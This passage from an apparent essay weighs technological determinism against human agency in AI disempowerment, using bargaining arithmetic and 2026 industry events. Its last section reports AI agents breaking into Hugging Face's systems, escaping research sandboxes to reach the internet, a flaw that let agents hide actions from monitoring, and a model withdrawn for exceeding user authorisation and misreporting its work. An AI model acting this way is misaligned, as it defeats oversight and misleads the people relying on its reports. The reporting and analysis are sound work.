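The last pair of mechanisms is psychological. People may become attached to AI systems that look after them or keep them company. Jedlička cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort while separated from their mothers. People may also resist AI systems. According to reactance theory, people who feel that a freedom is threatened become motivated to restore it, so someone whose AI assistant keeps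 telling her what to do may stop using it.

Of these mechanisms, only organised resistance and reactance clearly work against disempowerment. Attachment would probably speed it up, and the others could slow it or speed it up. This is consistent with Jedlička's main claim that the future could branch in many directions, but they give less reason for optimism than his complaint about missing negative feedback suggests.

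### The "social singularity"

Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a point at which AI becomes so capable, perhaps by improving itself, that society changes beyond recognition. Jedlička separates this technical event from a "social singularity", a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect AI to reach that point, whether or not it ever does. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so a protest or a delayed regulation doesn't qualify by itself.

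The forecast of a technological singularity could then prove false, because people who believe it may act to prevent the singularity. He also allows that people may ignore the warnings and the singularity may happen anyway.

Expecting a technology can also speed up its development. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), an essay by the historian G. Pascal Zachary, recalls the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 to warn President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. The letter helped start the Manhattan Project, whose scientists believed they were racing Germany. The Germans never made a sustained effort to build a bomb, so the Americans built theirs largely in response to a German weapon that they feared but that never existed.

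This supports Jedlička's claim that anticipation can itself be a cause, but it also shows why the claim is hard to use. He gives no way to tell beforehand whether fear of AI will lead to restraint or to a race, and "sufficiently powerful" reactions are easy to identify only after they have worked. He concedes that such upheavals are notoriously hard to predict, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

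### Who disappears behind "AI"

Leo Marx objected that the word "technology" hides the people who make decisions. Zachary makes a similar objection to the current debate about AI in an essay in Technology and Society. His main example is Bernie Sanders, the left-wing US senator, who released a video in October 2025 called "AI could wipe out the working class". Zachary thinks Sanders presents AI as an outside force that acts on Americans, with nobody in charge of it. He adds that nearly every influential American talks this way, including computer scientists, and that as a result they propose "guardrails" against AI's excesses and seldom discuss what people should build it for.

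The same way of speaking can serve the companies' interests. Google promises to develop AI responsibly, but Zachary points out that it doesn't say who defines responsibility, which presumably leaves the definition to Google's managers. Jedlička writes more directly that a few large American corporations, with the banks and government agencies that support them, control leading AI research.

Sanders is a weaker example than Zachary suggests. In the same video, he called for a 32-hour working week without loss of pay and much higher taxes on the wealthy, and said new technology should not just enrich a few billionaires. Talking about AI as a force didn't make him passive, although his proposals mostly deal with what happens after companies have built it.

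How far the objection applies to Kulveit and colleagues depends on the decisions in question. They write that "decision-makers at all levels" come under pressure to replace people, which is a fair description of how AI is adopted. Millions of employers decide separately whether to replace a clerk, and naming them all would explain little, just as a list of everyone who bought a snowmobile would not explain what happened to the Skolts.

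The development of the most advanced models is different, because only a handful of companies, run by a small group of people, can afford it. Explaining it only by incentives leaves out these people, who could be named, questioned and regulated. Whether they are free to act differently is a separate question.

Zachary ends by urging scholars to go back to Winner, and does not conclude that determinism is simply a mistake. He quotes "Where Technological Determinism Went", an essay from about 25 years ago in which Winner remarked that most people outside universities believed they had to scramble to keep up with technical change. Winner thought the social constructivists' concepts were useful for history but "distinctly impotent" for dealing with current problems. Zachary thinks this is still true, and suggests taking the constraints that technical systems impose more seriously.

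### What people can still withhold

The most serious reply to Jedlička is that past resistance worked because workers, soldiers and taxpayers could withhold something others needed. If AI supplies it instead, people may protest as much as before and achieve nothing.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes this more exact by applying bargaining theory to the hope that people will keep their influence because AI will continue to need what they supply. It uses the Nash bargaining solution, in which two parties reach the agreement that maximises the product of their gains. Each party's gain is measured against its fallback, which is what it would get if the talks failed. If the parties have equal bargaining power and are dividing money, each gets its fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks are subtracted.

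Suppose a studio and its writers can earn 100 together. If they fail to agree, the writers can earn 20 elsewhere and the studio earns nothing. The writers then get

20 + (100 − 20 − 0)/2 = 60

Now suppose AI lets the studio earn 60 without them. The writers are as good as they were, and the two sides can still earn 100 together, but the writers' share falls to

20 + (100 − 20 − 60)/2 = 30

If the studio could earn 80 without them, they would get 20, no more than they could earn elsewhere. People's leverage depends on how well the other side can manage without them, so they can lose it well before they stop being useful. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* makes the similar point that productivity can rise while workers' bargaining power falls if AI makes their expertise less scarce.

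People can also bargain by imposing costs, as *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* recognises. If a viewer boycott of AI-written films would reduce what the studio could earn alone from 60 to 40, the writers' share would go back up to 40. A tax or a blockade could have the same effect. This leverage may last longer than the power to withhold work, but a boycott works only if viewers have money to spend, and a tax needs a government willing to collect it.

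Kulveit and colleagues make most of this reply themselves when they discuss strikes and soldiers who refuse orders. They describe revolution as the population's last resort and think that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. They give reasons for expecting collective action to fail, though only briefly.

Jedlička notices the passage about revolution but doesn't explain how protesters would overcome an automated security force. His closest answer is that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better able to organise than earlier ones. That could help them for a while, but AI is expected to make their skills less scarce. He also accepts that a government might suppress an uprising and so fix a society's path permanently, which is very close to the outcome in the gradual scenarios.

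Others think people will keep some means of control. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. As with the pensioners, this depends on whether officials respect the result, and on what would happen to them if they didn't. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) suggests that people could bargain together over the information AI companies want, since a group with a large pool of data has power that its members don't have individually. This works only for information that isn't already public, because people can't withhold what a company has already copied.

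Much of the disagreement therefore comes down to timing. Suppose people's anger rises in proportion to the share of work that AI does, *s*, and their leverage falls in proportion to it. The pressure they can apply is then

pressure = *s* × (1 − *s*)

Suppose people's anger equals the share of work AI does, their leverage equals the share humans still do, and the pressure they can exert is the product of the two. That pressure is 0.09 when AI does 10% of the work, 0.25 at 50%, and 0.09 again at 90%. At 90%, people are nine times as angry as they were at 10% but can do no more about it. Real anger and leverage won't follow such simple rules. If wages rise for a while, as in the model that Kulveit and colleagues use, anger may come even later, when people have less leverage.

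Anticipation would change this. If forecasts made people half as angry as they could be while AI did only 10% of the work, the pressure would be 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, nearly twice the earlier peak. This is probably the best answer Jedlička's theory offers to the problem of lost leverage, although he doesn't present it as one. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, similarly argues that governments must pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after their citizens.

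### Restraint and competition in 2026

If automatism holds for AI companies, we would expect them to keep developing and releasing more capable systems whatever their managers think of the risks. Several events in 2026 are relevant to this prediction.

In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the version of automatism based on Dafoe's account of competition, since a company expects to be able to hold back only when its rivals are well behind.

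But the change shows what Anthropic was willing to promise, not what it was able to do. Its managers chose the new wording, and a company that cites its rivals may be describing a real constraint or excusing a preference. Only a case in which Anthropic had both a clear lead and a safety problem would show which.

OpenAI's decisions are evidence for the opposite view. In July its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models.

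No rival had agreed to stop, so these pauses are evidence against any strict version of automatism. However, they lasted less than four weeks in total. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the second pause began. The pauses were also partial, because OpenAI kept selling its existing models. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, mentions two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which OpenAI released in late September during the second pause.

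OpenAI spent the September pause looking for weaknesses by having teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. Ellul would have recognised this as a technique of the second degree, since OpenAI was using AI to control AI. But OpenAI also cut off internet access for the models in training, which restricted the activity itself. Ellul thought technical systems could not make this kind of correction. People did make it here, but only after two security failures.

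Outsiders can't yet tell whether 11 days was long enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this by late October.

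The clearest case of restraint over a product was OpenAI's decision in late September to withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. etnet's *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, who works on safety systems at OpenAI, as saying that the model was not ready and had got worse at staying within the limits of what users had authorised and at telling them accurately what kind of work it had done. People with the authority to stop the release used it, even in a very competitive market.

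But Ellul could easily reply that a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a worse tool. Managers who compared it with the existing version by ordinary technical standards might have rejected it without any concern for public safety. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so it had reason to fear another break-in. The decision would be stronger evidence of free choice if the model had done exactly what customers wanted and the company had still held it back.

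The delay was also brief. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks later. That could mean that competition prevented a longer delay, or that seven weeks was enough to fix the faults. In the second case, the release would not by itself show that OpenAI had lost control.

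The heads of both companies had meanwhile supported slower development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic set out three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that they needed to pace the frontier. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to only one of the steps without waiting for others, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised to match it. The other two steps, coordination within the industry and between governments, depended on rivals.

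This is consistent with Anthropic's February policy, and with the idea that each company would accept a limit if the others did. Bloomberg still described OpenAI and Anthropic as locked in a heated battle in November, when OpenAI was advertising that its new model beat Anthropic's best on one benchmark and Anthropic was days from selling shares to the public. Two months is too short to conclude that coordination has failed. The governments that limited their battleships in 1922 could count one another's ships, but a company can't easily see what a rival is training. Evaluators inside each company could supply some of that information, if they can also check whether the company has fixed the problems they find.
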